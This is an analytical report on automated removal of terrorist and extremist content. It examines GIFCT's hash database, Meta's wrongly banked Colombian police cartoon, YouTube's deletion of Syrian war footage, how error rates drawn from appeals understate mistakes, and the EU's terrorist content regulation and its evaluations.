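GIFCT says it widened the scope partly to correct what it calls an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the counterterrorism field. This reason is convincing for attackers' own footage. Footage filmed by the far-right gunmen who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, a synagogue in Halle and a supermarket in Buffalo accounts for about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the database. The original rule would have excluded all of it, even though it is at least as violent as much Islamic State propaganda and people copied it very widely.

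The rule for such footage is also fairly narrow. Members can add hashes for an attack only after GIFCT's board makes a formal decision to allow it. Since a revision in 2025, the category has covered material such as a perpetrator's or accomplice's livestream of murder or attempted murder. GIFCT publishes the place and date of every attack for which it has allowed hashes under this rule, so outsiders can check how it uses the power.

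The database was justified by terrorism, but its purpose has also widened somewhat. GIFCT's procedure covers "mass violence" as well, so an attack can be included without a political motive. The 13 attacks on the list include shootings at a bank in Louisville and a school in Perry, Iowa. These two account for only 44 hashes, and there is little reason to want a killer's own livestream to circulate.

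The glorification label, which applies to about 70% of all hashes (76% of 92%), or roughly 1.7 million, is harder to judge. A reviewer can establish fairly easily whether a gunman filmed an attack, but whether a video glorifies one depends on its tone and audience, and on what the reviewer knows about both. EU law uses the same word in its definition of terrorist content, and FRA found that this wording makes it difficult for authorities to separate such content from lawful expression of radical views. The dispute over "shaheed" at Meta involved a similar question.

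But a file with a behaviour label may still have been within the original scope. GIFCT's criteria also consider who produced the material, and an official Islamic State video celebrating a bombing would meet the old rule and now also carry the glorification label. If most of the 1.7 million hashes are like this, the label mainly describes material that members could always have listed. GIFCT's annual figures don't show how many hashes come from entities on the UN list or how many concern each ideology. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much new and more debatable material the label has brought in, or whether the database still concentrates on Islamist groups.

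GIFCT can answer the charge of mission creep by saying that it justified the extension. It announced its plans, asked outside experts for proposals and published their report before it changed the criteria, which is much more than a company does when it quietly adds a group to a secret list. But GIFCT has published no error rate for the original category or any of the later ones. Adding attackers' footage still looks like a sound correction, because the material is easy to identify. The missing error rate is a serious gap for glorification, where reviewers are much more likely to disagree.

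The database has also expanded to services where people store files as well as publish them, including Dropbox and MEGA, which have connected to it or are connecting. A researcher who keeps an archive of propaganda in cloud storage is not spreading it. GIFCT says that members mainly check user-generated content, which could include such an archive, and it lets each company decide how to use the hashes.

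### Who checks the entries

A hash cannot be turned back into the file it came from, and GIFCT does not store the source files, so only someone with the original or a matching copy can judge whether an entry belongs in the database. In practice, that is the company that added the hash or another company that has found a match on its own platform. Outside researchers can't examine the entries, because only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access.

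A company that adds a hash and later deletes the original file can no longer review its decision unless another copy turns up. Each member deletes content after its own retention period, and GIFCT lists the loss of the original as one reason a member may remove a hash. Members may also remove hashes after reviewing their past submissions, after comments from another member, or because extremist groups have changed how they use an image or phrase.

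Comments from other members are therefore an important check. Members can record whether they agree with an entry's labels and with its inclusion in the database. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes, or roughly 48,000, had any such feedback. GIFCT reports that the vast majority of the comments were favourable, which is mildly reassuring, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so the rate of agreement is not a reliable estimate of accuracy. A hash without feedback might be correct, or no other company might have looked at the file behind it.

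In 2024 GIFCT asked START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, to lead a working group on the accuracy and transparency of the database. The group held several sessions with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. START then led the writing of GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which examined the criteria for inclusion, how members use the database and how well it works. GIFCT (2025) said the review produced "concrete recommendations" for improving transparency and accuracy, and promised to implement them during 2025. Its plans after the review included refining the criteria for inclusion and finding out what keeps members from giving feedback.

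About 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2024, and the share was still about 2% a year later. Meanwhile, GIFCT had launched Compass, a portal with research and other resources, based partly on the working group's findings, according to GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*. Compass may help moderators make better decisions, but only members can use it, so it does not improve public transparency. The database chapter in GIFCT's 2025 report does not list which of START's recommendations GIFCT had carried out.

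BSR, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew, takes a more favourable view of GIFCT's openness. It says GIFCT responded to criticism from civil society by consulting widely, making an explanatory video and publishing detailed reports, and that this helped build trust in the integrity of the database. BSR is not fully independent, because it also works with GIFCT on human rights reviews of member companies. Still, anyone can read GIFCT's criteria and the totals for each label, which is more than Meta discloses about its list of banned groups and people. GIFCT's figures do not include any measure of how often an entry is wrong.

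A shared list can be easier to check if its operator keeps the files. Tech Against Terrorism, which has helped GIFCT advise prospective members, maintains a smaller list of 213,512 hashes and an archive of 53,990 verified files. Its staff can go back to a file when someone questions a hash, which GIFCT's staff often cannot do. The drawback is that the operator has to store a large collection of terrorist material securely.

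### The Colombian police cartoon

One wrong entry in a hash list can cause many wrongful removals. The best-documented example comes from Meta's own lists. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". When Meta removed the post in January 2022, it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

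The software had matched the cartoon with an image in one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which are lists of hashes. Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning or leave them alone, and can check old posts as well as new uploads against it. The cartoon was in a bank for criminal organisations, which Meta bans under the same policy as terrorist groups. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank for this policy, so either two people misread the cartoon or the check did not work as Meta described.

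Users appealed against 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 times, a success rate of 98%. Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke none of its rules, so the other five appeals should have succeeded too. One of them must have come from the user who took the case to the Board. On that appeal, Meta dropped its original reason for the removal but upheld the removal under its rule against violence and incitement.

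Meta's reviewers thus decided 210 times that the cartoon was acceptable, but it stayed in the bank. Each successful appeal restored one user's post and left the entry in place, so the software could keep deleting other copies. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the company still hadn't reviewed the image when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the user's post and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts.

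The complaints system had worked for nearly everyone who used it, but the entry that caused the complaints remained uncorrected. The 210 users who won had no reason to go to the Board. Meta corrected the entry because one of the few users who lost took the case there.

The total number of removals is not public. After a long process to verify the figure, Meta barred the Board from publishing it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. The Board said only that the number was significant. It must have been at least 215, and was probably much higher, since many people never appeal.

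### How one mistake multiplies

As with the #AlAqsa entry on Meta's hashtag blocklist, one wrong hash affects every post that matches it, so even a list with few wrong entries can cause many wrongful removals. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 images, 990 are listed correctly and 10 wrongly. If people post each correctly listed image 10 times and each wrongly listed image 1,000 times, the software removes 9,900 posts rightly and 10,000 wrongly. Only about half of the removals are right, even though 99% of the entries are.

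Wrongly listed images could well circulate more than correctly listed ones. Propagandists have a reason to alter or drop an image once platforms block it, while people who share a popular cartoon that was listed by mistake don't know to avoid it. The share of entries that are wrong, which an audit of the list would measure, can therefore be far lower than the share of removals that are wrong. An operator needs to know how many posts each entry matches and should check the entries with the most matches first.

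The mistake with the cartoon probably did not spread beyond Meta. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told the Board that the bank was likely in-house and that it was unclear whether Meta's banks included GIFCT's hashes (CDT, 2022). An image that Meta had filed under criminal organisations would also fit GIFCT's criteria poorly. But a wrongly labelled protest image could enter the shared database in much the same way. If several platforms removed matches automatically, people would lose their posts on all of them, and someone who won an appeal on one would still have to appeal on the others.

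The Board recommended that Meta re-examine listed images that attract many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong entries, and publish how often its banks contain harmless content, broken down by policy. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It accepted the first recommendation in part and said it would introduce the changes gradually, because different teams run different banks. More teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a listed image after a small number of successful appeals if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals against its removal. Staff then review the image again. Since 210 of the 215 appeals over the cartoon succeeded, almost any sensible setting would have suspended it early.

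On the second recommendation, Meta said that some established banks already flag images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. It would work towards time limits for every bank but would not set a universal one. It declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could mislead people without the context that later steps in its system may correct a matching error. The cartoon case gives this argument limited support, because appeals corrected 210 of the removals. But those users lost their posts for a time, and users who did not appeal had to wait until the Board took up the case. An error rate for the bank would have included the mistake even if nobody had appealed.

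A circuit breaker would be harder to build for GIFCT's database. Meta controls both its banks and the appeals against their results, so it can connect them. With a shared list, one company adds the hash and another receives the appeals. A platform that restores a user's post can record its disagreement in the database, but the hash stays there unless the company that submitted it reviews and removes it. A successful appeal on one platform would protect users of the others only if platforms reported every such appeal and GIFCT had a rule for suspending a hash after enough reports. GIFCT mentions no such rule in its published account of the database. Only about 2% of hashes have feedback, so a rule that relied on voluntary reports would rarely take effect.

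## The removal of war-crimes evidence from YouTube and Facebook

A circuit breaker triggered by successful appeals works only if the people affected can appeal, and in a war zone many of them can't. In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and within three months it had closed many channels that documented the war in Syria. YouTube removed hundreds of thousands of videos, including footage of possible war crimes. Much of what is known about these removals comes from a small group of archivists who had kept copies.

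### The 2017 removals

Syrian activists had posted footage on YouTube since the 2011 protests, because the service was free and they could upload from the field. YouTube's August 2017 announcement, *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, reported that machine learning had more than doubled the number of videos the company removed for violent extremism. YouTube took down over 75% of these videos before any person flagged them. The company also said its systems had in many cases proved more accurate than people at flagging violations, but the announcement gave no error rate.

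Hadi Al Khatib co-founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to preserve footage of crimes by all sides in the war. He reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had shut some 180 channels since June, according to Arab News' *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017). The Intercept reported 900 closures, apparently confusing the number reviewed with the number closed. By mid-September the Archive had worked with YouTube to recover about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos, and another 150,000 videos were waiting for a decision.

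The closures involved human reviewers, who decided whether to remove the videos that YouTube's system flagged. A spokesperson said the reviewers were right "the vast majority of time", yet YouTube twice closed and restored the channel of the Shaam News Network, which had nearly 400,000 videos. Closing a channel removes every video on it, so a few wrong decisions can remove a great many videos even if reviewers rarely make mistakes.

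### What the Syrian Archive counted

The Syrian Archive, now part of the organisation Mnemonic, selects accounts that post human rights material and copies their posts to its own servers. Each month a script checks whether the originals are still online, so the archive can find missing videos even if no one has complained.

In 2019, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the Archive and two digital rights groups, counted at least 206,077 videos that had become unavailable on YouTube by May of that year. Of these, 381 showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that 361,061 of 1,748,358 archived videos, or 21%, were unavailable by June 2020. In March 2021 Rudaw reported that almost a quarter of the collection was offline.

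Part of the increase came at about the time YouTube reduced human review. In March 2020, when the pandemic emptied its offices, the company announced that software would remove some videos without a reviewer. Jeff Deutch of the Archive told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the missing share had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020 (Taipei Times, 2020). He called this a rough doubling, though it is an increase of about half. The timing suggests that reviewers had been preventing some mistakes, but without monthly figures it's hard to separate the effect of reduced review from other changes.

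The Archive's totals include videos that their owners deleted or made private, so they overstate what YouTube removed. But they leave out videos that YouTube removed and later restored. By 2020 Mnemonic had supported successful requests to reinstate 650,357 items. These are better evidence of error, because the platforms put the material back. If all of these items were YouTube videos in the Syrian collection and stayed online, more than a million of its 1.75 million videos, or 58%, had been offline at some point.

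No comparable count exists for Facebook because the company restricted outside researchers' access to the interface that the Archive's script would have needed. In 2017 the Archive had six staff and a budget of $96,000, some of which came from Google, YouTube's owner.

### Cited links and test uploads

In April 2020, Human Rights Watch also checked the links in its own reports to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that supported allegations of abuse. Its reports had linked to at least 5,396 such posts between 2007 and February 2020, and 619 of the links, or 11%, no longer worked. The error messages rarely included a reason, so the owners may have deleted some of the posts themselves.

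Human Rights Watch could cite only posts that had stayed online long enough for a researcher to find them, so its 11% figure is not an estimate of how much evidence the platforms removed. The sample leaves out posts that a platform blocked at upload or deleted within minutes. Filters are designed to act that fast, so these are the removals in which automation played the largest part.

In 2023 the BBC tested how Instagram and YouTube handled war footage by uploading four videos of killings from dummy accounts. The videos came from Ihor Zakharenko, who had been documenting attacks on civilians in Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Post, the platforms deleted all four within ten minutes, and three of them within one minute. The BBC knew what the videos showed, so it could recognize the mistake without relying on a complaint.

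Four videos are a very small sample, though. If platforms removed only half of all such footage, they would still delete all four about one time in 16. Platforms may also treat new accounts with no history as more suspicious than a known photographer's. The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* (2023) describes the BBC's findings as a problem with the removal of graphic videos, so they are weak evidence about terrorism classifiers in particular.

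### When propaganda is the evidence

People who commit war crimes sometimes film them and post the footage. In August 2017, while YouTube was removing Syrian channels, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people. The warrant relied largely on seven videos from social media, some of them posted by his own unit. A Swedish court jailed a former Syrian rebel for life after investigators found a video of him taking part in the execution of seven captured soldiers.

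Propaganda can also contain evidence against the propagandists' enemies. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, saved Islamic State videos filmed where the US-led coalition had bombed. At least once, the coalition asked Airwars for a deleted Islamic State video that showed civilian harm from one of the coalition's own strikes.

A filter that made no errors could still destroy evidence of war crimes. An investigator may need an executioner's own recording, which a platform has good reason to remove from public view. An audit would count that removal as correct, but the evidence is lost unless someone keeps a copy. A better classifier would not prevent this loss, though it would reduce mistaken removals, such as when a witness's footage of a bombed hospital looks like an extremist video.

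### Removals without complaints

Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that a video is nearly impossible to restore if the person who posted it is dead, under arrest or without access to email, all of which are common in war zones. Even a user who is alive and online may not appeal. In June 2020 YouTube removed more than a dozen videos by Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib, and nobody appealed. When the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, YouTube said it had made a mistake and restored 17 videos. If the foundation had not asked, YouTube's appeals record would not have shown the error.

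Yahya Daoud, a Syrian rescue worker, had used his Facebook account since 2011 to document his life during the war. In May 2020 he posted a photograph of a woman who had died in a 2012 massacre, and by the end of the month Facebook had deleted the account without explanation. He tried to appeal and failed. Even if the deletion was a mistake, Facebook's appeals record would still show it as correct.

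Viewers can sometimes report that a video is gone when its owner can't, but only if they saw it before it was removed. In the first quarter of 2020, automated systems flagged 93.4% of the 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed, and the company took down about half of those before anyone had watched them. Most of the 6.1 million had nothing to do with terrorism or war, but footage of an airstrike can also be removed before anyone watches it, and the uploader may then be the only person outside the company who knows it existed.

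A European police officer who investigates war crimes told Human Rights Watch that a video that has been online for a while almost always leaves traces, because people mention it, and he can then ask the platform for it. If the platform blocks a video at upload, he has no way to learn that it exists and so can't request it, which can end a case. Prosecutors and judges will not record the loss, because they don't know that anything is missing.

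### Error rates drawn from appeals

A platform might estimate its errors by dividing the number of successful appeals by the number of removals. If *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly removed items whose owners appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, then

estimated error rate = *e* × *a* × *s*

Since *a* and *s* are both below one in practice, the estimate is too low. Worse, *a* varies between groups of users, so the estimate can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that a platform removes 10,000 videos from a war zone and 10,000 from a peaceful country:

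| | War zone | Peaceful country |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 40 (2%) | 150 (30%) |
| Successful appeals (half) | 20 | 75 |
| Error rate estimated from appeals | 0.2% | 0.75% |
| Real error rate | 20% | 5% |

The platform makes four times as many mistakes in the war zone, but anyone counting mistakes from its appeals data would find almost four times as many in the peaceful country. If engineers use these data to decide which errors to fix, they will work on the wrong ones. Retraining the classifier on appeal results would have a similar effect, because the training data would contain few examples of wrongly removed war footage.

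Facebook's figures for "terrorist propaganda" show how much an error rate based only on successful appeals can understate mistakes. In the first quarter of 2020, the company removed 6.3 million items and users appealed against 180,100 removals, or about 3%. Facebook restored 22,900 items after an appeal and another 199,200 without one, so appeals accounted for only about a tenth of the restorations. The error rate is 0.4% if only items restored after an appeal are counted and 3.5% if all restored items are. These rates are approximate because some of the restored items may have been removed in earlier quarters, and even the higher rate includes only mistakes that Facebook found.

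For graphic violence, by contrast, Facebook restored 119,500 items after appeals and only 1,500 without them. It may have made few other mistakes in that category, or it may not have looked for them. The large number of terrorist propaganda items restored without appeals could mean that staff found a faulty hash or model and reversed its removals in bulk. Checking a sample of all removals by hand would show how many errors remain, but only if Facebook kept the videos it blocks at upload long enough to check them.

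### The platforms' replies

YouTube gave almost the same answer to ITPro (*YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*, 2017) and to the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2020. It said that with so many videos it sometimes makes the wrong call, and that it acts quickly to reinstate a video "when it's brought to our attention". The company restored a great deal of footage, but this policy relies on users, reporters and archivists to find its mistakes.

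In 2017 YouTube also advised activists to label their videos as documentation of rights violations and to add context. This advice is useful for new uploads, but it doesn't help with old videos whose owners have died, and propagandists can label their videos the same way.

### Exceptions, preservation and access

Platforms can make exceptions for documentation. Meta generally bans posts that identify prisoners of war, but it left up a video of Armenian prisoners behind a warning screen because the footage was part of the evidence investigators were using. The Oversight Board upheld the decision. By August 2026, the Board had also asked Meta to clarify how it weighs the factors in its newsworthiness exception, according to Meta's list of recommendations. Such an exception depends on someone recognising what a video shows, which is much harder with an unknown witness's upload than with footage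 that human rights groups have already verified.

A platform can also make a video harder to find without deleting it. Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* suggests blurring graphic images or showing a post only to people who have its exact address. This would limit the video's spread while the platform works out what it is.

Human Rights Watch proposed an archive for material that has to come down. The proposal was partly modelled on the American system for child sexual abuse material, in which companies must remove the material, preserve it for a time and send a copy to a national centre. The archive would be independent of governments, would not automatically notify the police, and would be open to approved researchers and journalists. Storing everything would be dangerous because a leak could expose witnesses and the people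 who filmed, so Human Rights Watch wanted narrow criteria for what to keep, and rules on access and security.

Investigators also need a legal way to obtain the files. The International Criminal Court and UN investigators can't compel American companies to hand over content, so the court sometimes asks a member state's police to obtain an order on its behalf. Twitter refused to give Human Rights Watch copies of missing posts, citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits disclosure of users' content. In August 2020, Facebook used the same law to oppose a request from Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide and wanted posts by Myanmar officials that Facebook had removed. Later that month, Facebook gave UN investigators data on Myanmar that it had preserved since 2018. Facebook was thus able to preserve and share evidence for a case it already knew was important.

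In the case of the Armenian prisoners, the Oversight Board recommended a general protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with the authorities, and asked Meta to publish the protocol. Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in part in its *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video*.

Legislation has moved slowly. In 2020 Human Rights Watch expected the European Union's planned rules on terrorist content to make platforms keep removed items for six months, a short time for war-crimes cases, which often begin years later. Gribanova (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory*, proposed adding a stronger duty to the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Platforms would have to securely store removed material that may show international crimes. International courts, UN investigators and national prosecutors could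 apply for access, but a government that had requested the removal could not.

That was still only a proposal in November 2025. As of 2026, no independent archive of the kind Human Rights Watch wanted is publicly known to receive removed material from the platforms. Investigators still depend heavily on companies' own retention policies and on groups that copy posts before they disappear. One such group, Mnemonic, archived more than 25,000 records a day during the war in Gaza, according to New Lines Magazine's *Preserving the Ephemera of War*. It opens its collections to investigators on request, but it cannot save posts that are removed before it copies them.

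## The European Union's rules on terrorist content

The European rules that Human Rights Watch was waiting for in 2020 became Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022. As expected, platforms must keep content they remove under the regulation for six months, so that courts, complaint handlers and criminal investigators can still examine it. The rest of the regulation mainly concerns removing content quickly. Member states could already order removals, but typically only in criminal proceedings involving a judge or prosecutor. They can now give this power to an administrative body or the police.

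### Removal orders and specific measures

Each member state designates at least one competent authority. When the authority judges a post to be terrorist content, it can send the hosting company a removal order. The company has one hour to delete the post or block access to it in the EU. The company and the user can challenge the order in the courts of the country that issued it. A company that persistently fails to obey orders can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

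The authority can also intervene in a company's own moderation by declaring that its service is "exposed to terrorist content". Two removal orders within 12 months can be enough for this declaration. The company must then take "specific measures" against such content. It chooses the measures itself, but must have people oversee any automated tools it uses. The measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and respectful of users' freedom of expression. The company must report them to the authority, handle complaints from users whose posts it removes, and publish yearly figures on removals, complaints and reinstated posts.

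The threshold of two orders is the same for services of every size. It applies to a platform with a billion posts a year and to a forum with ten thousand, although two orders would give the forum a rate of orders per post 100,000 times as high. One official who applies the regulation told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that it was normal for a company to host terrorist content twice or more. Most of the officials responsible for these decisions wanted clearer guidance on when to make them.

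The Commission's first draft, from 2018, went further. It would have allowed every hosting company to adopt such measures on its own initiative and required any company that received a single order to adopt them. Critics objected that this came close to making companies monitor everything their users post, which EU law forbids governments to require. The final text limits the duty to services that an authority has declared exposed. Some people FRA interviewed think the problem remains, because a company may be unable to meet the authority's expectations without scanning everything.

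### Why companies remove too much

A company that ignores a removal order risks a fine, and one that receives two orders risks a formal demand to tighten its moderation. If a company deletes a lawful post, the user has to notice, complain and perhaps go to court over that one post. A civil society expert told FRA that over-censoring carries no legal risk for platforms. That is slightly exaggerated, since the regulation requires companies to respect users' rights, but it is fairly accurate in practice.

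The effect on a company's decisions is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a post is terrorist content, *L* the cost to the company of leaving a terrorist post up, and *W* the cost to the company of removing a harmless one. Removal is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If leaving up a terrorist post costs the company as much as removing a harmless one, the company should remove any post that is more likely than not to be terrorist content. If leaving up the terrorist post costs 19 times as much, the cut-off falls to 5%, and the company will remove some posts that are 95% likely to be harmless. A better classifier would leave fewer posts in doubt, but the company would still have the same reason to remove the doubtful ones.

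Some difference between the two costs is justified, because a call to murder that stays online can do more harm than the loss of an ordinary post. But *W* includes only what a wrongful removal costs the company, not the harm to a user who loses an account or to a prosecutor who needed the video.

Other officials told FRA that companies would avoid removing too much anyway, because their business depends on users' posts. Meta's voluntary cutback of automated enforcement in 2025 partly supports this view, though it did not cover searches for terrorist material. But a company loses very little revenue when it wrongly deletes a few thousand posts about Syria, so commercial interest is probably a weak protection for the people these filters affect most.

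Authorities had rarely used their power to demand specific measures when FRA did its research, so much of the concern about those measures is about what might happen. The threat of regulation seems to have influenced platforms even before the law was adopted. Experts with moderation experience said large platforms stepped up their efforts during negotiations, apparently hoping to make the law unnecessary. Some officials consider this kind of pressure one of the law's aims.

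The authorities are also supposed to check that a company's measures don't violate users' rights. Some told FRA they would assess this. Others said their national law did not give them this task, or doubted that they had the training to recognise discrimination. In those countries there may be an accountability gap, because the authority that demands stricter moderation does not examine what the company wrongly removes as a result.

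### What the interviews can establish

The Commission asked FRA to study the regulation's effect on fundamental rights as evidence for the Commission's evaluation. FRA interviewed 62 people from three groups: officials who apply the regulation, employees of hosting companies, and experts from civil society and universities. FRA's staff conducted the interviews between July 2024 and January 2025. The average interview lasted about 90 minutes.

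Interviews like these can show that a practice exists somewhere and why people follow it, but not how common it is or how many wrongful removals it causes. FRA did not test any platform's decisions. It identifies the people it quotes only by professional group, so readers cannot tell which company a criticism concerns. Company employees have a reason to describe their systems favourably, and campaigners are likely to have seen mainly the failures. The findings are therefore most convincing where people from different groups agree, or where someone describes a specific procedure in detail.

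Interviewees from all three groups expected pressure to keep terrorist content off platforms to push companies towards automated tools, even though the regulation does not require them and they produce many false positives. The risk is greater for companies that have no experience with such tools or little expertise in fundamental rights.

### Human review in name only

Company employees told FRA that a human moderator generally assesses a post before the platform removes it as terrorist content. People with moderation experience said that, besides hash matches, tools may also automatically remove posts with a set phrase or an image such as a headless body, because the violation is considered clear enough. One interviewee said that during high-risk events, such as public protests, the platform removed everything its tools flagged before reviewing it, and the review could take up to 24 hours.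 A post calling people to a demonstration that evening could therefore be restored too late to be useful.

When a person does review a flag, the quality of the review depends on the flag's source. Content reported by an authority goes straight to specialist teams inside the company. Content flagged by software, which is the overwhelming majority, goes to frontline moderators, many of whom work for outside contractors. The least expert reviewers therefore handle the flags that no person has yet considered.

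According to interviewees, outsourced moderators may have 10 to 20 seconds for each decision. That can be long enough to recognize an Islamic State execution video with the group's logo on it, but not to watch a two-minute speech or work out an unfamiliar dialect. The moderators also have quotas for processing posts and limits on how many they may pass to a specialist. One expert described a moderator who could escalate only one case an hour and would choose "Remove" for the others because it was safer.

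At 15 seconds per decision, a moderator handles up to 240 posts an hour. If 5% are hard to judge, that is 12 posts, and a moderator allowed to escalate only one has to guess on the other 11. Training doesn't help much with these posts, because it usually covers only the obvious signs of terrorist content. Some companies have detailed internal guidance but provide it only in English, even to moderators who work in other languages.

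Such a review is nominal, because the person making the final decision has too little time and information to disagree with the software. It can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 40% of a tool's flags are right and that hurried reviewers confirm 90% of all its flags. If the company treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, it will record a precision of 90%. To find the real figure, it would have to give a sample of the same posts to specialists who have enough time and don't know what the tool decided.

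Some of the officials interviewed defended automation as necessary for companies that handle very large amounts of content, and acceptable if people oversee it. Interviewees generally agreed that machine-learning tools had improved considerably, but thought people still overestimated them. One civil-society expert said that the models wrongly flag only slightly more content than overworked human moderators do. If that is right, adding more reviewers under the same quotas would prevent few mistakes. Several interviewees therefore wanted companies to improve staffing, working conditions and guidance before relying more on human moderation.

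### Appeals to the same tool

Experts FRA interviewed said that at some companies the person who removed a post also decides the appeal, while at others the appeal goes to the same software, trained on the same data, that first assessed the post. Unless a person intervenes, an appeal to the same software is unlikely to succeed, because a classifier that receives the same post and uses the same threshold will normally produce the same result, even if the first one was wrong.

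In the Colombian police cartoon case, human reviewers accepted 210 of 215 appeals. If Meta's matching software had decided the appeals, it could have rejected them all, and anyone who measured error by counting successful appeals would have concluded that the system made no mistakes.

Interviewees said that some companies close an appeal if no one reviews it within a set time, such as 48 hours, and don't restore the post. A platform can also block a user's whole account immediately for a terrorism violation, when other violations would lead to a warning or a temporary suspension. A user who can't log in may be unable to appeal. People accused of the most serious violations may therefore find it hardest to correct a mistake.

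People who expect to lose their accounts may also stop posting. Experts reported that members of migrant communities avoid certain subjects or alter their spelling to get past filters. One said that people were censoring themselves about Gaza and Lebanon because it is hard to discuss events there without naming Hezbollah. FRA acknowledges that this effect is difficult to measure. Filters' error rates don't include it, because those rates cover only posts that people wrote.

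### Transparency reports without the necessary detail

The regulation's yearly transparency reports should help outsiders find such problems, but FRA found that they don't contain enough information to measure over-removal. Many reports combine terrorist content with broader categories such as "public security" or "violent content". They often don't separate what the company found itself from what an authority reported to it, and they give no breakdown by region or language. Some companies publish no report, and others show theirs only to their own users.

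An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose 2% of a platform's removals are mistaken in most languages, but 30% are mistaken in one language that accounts for a fiftieth of all removals. The overall error rate is then about 2.6%. Even an accurate report of that average would not show that removals in the one language were mistaken 15 times as often as in the others.

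Companies have more detailed data than they publish. One company employee told FRA that staff watch removals and appeals closely and investigate when either rises sharply. This can catch a sudden fault, such as a bad hash, but is less likely to catch an error that has been constant for years or that affects people who do not appeal. An official from one competent authority complained that even the authorities cannot find out how much legitimate content platforms take down.

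### The Dutch authority

Removal orders get much more careful attention. For the Dutch government research centre WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), the consultancy Ecorys studied how the Netherlands uses these orders. The Dutch authority, the ATKM, has no automated detection tools, so specialised staff search public sources by hand. In principle, several reviewers assess each item, and they explicitly consider its context and freedom of expression. They also check with the police that a removal would not disrupt an investigation.

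About three quarters of what the staff flag does not lead to an order. Some of it is extremist but doesn't clearly meet the legal definition of terrorist content, and some has already disappeared. In 2024 and 2025 the ATKM issued about 330 orders, around a fifth of the EU total, and companies obeyed almost all of them on time. At that rate, the staff would have flagged roughly 1,300 items in two years. A moderator spending 15 seconds on each would need about five and a half hours to review them all.

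The evaluators found no sign that the ATKM systematically orders the removal of lawful content. They relied on documents, 28 interviews, case studies of other countries and two workshops, and they acknowledge that no court had reviewed the authority's judgement because nobody had appealed. The absence of appeals is weak evidence that its orders were correct, because people in war zones also rarely appealed when platforms removed footage. The authority's procedure is a better reason for confidence, since its staff are willing to reject most of what they find.

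The Dutch evaluation nevertheless recommends that the ATKM prioritize automated detection. Manual searching is the main bottleneck, and the authority probably finds only part of the terrorist content online. Software could search at night and at weekends, and it need not make removals less accurate if people continue to assess each item as they do now. But if it finds ten times as many items, the same number of staff will have a tenth as much time for each one. The Dutch results come from careful handling of fewer than two flagged items a day, and they provide little evidence about platforms, which remove most terrorist content under their own rules, without a removal order.

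### The Commission's evaluation

By December 2025 national authorities had sent 2,032 removal orders, according to the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counterterrorism agenda published in February. They had also sent more than 97,900 referrals, in which an authority reports content and the company decides under its own rules whether to remove it. The Commission promised to evaluate the regulation by the end of 2026 and then explore strengthening it, while simplifying it where possible and preserving the safeguards for fundamental rights.

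The European Commission adopted the evaluation on 30 November 2026 and concluded that the rules had been effective. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports that authorities issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026. It also reports that, as of April 2025, content had come down in 92% of cases after an order. No proposal to revise the regulation was publicly known by early December 2026.

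The 92% figure measures compliance, so it would be just as high if a third of the orders had concerned lawful posts, as long as companies obeyed them. The evaluation's figures also don't show how much terrorist content remains online. The Dutch evaluators faced the same difficulty because nobody had measured the amount before the law took effect. Authorities are using these powers more often, issuing about twice as many orders per month in 2026 as before and nearly three times as many referrals.

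Referrals now outnumber orders by more than 50 to 1. Supporters value them for being quicker and less burdensome. The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only binding orders for terrorist content, and the Dutch evaluation recommends that the government consider referrals. Opponents fear that referrals let a private company, rather than a public authority, decide what is removed, and that they weaken legal safeguards. That concern is reasonable, because a removal order is a formal legal decision that a user can challenge in court, whereas a company acting on a referral applies its own, usually broader, rules.

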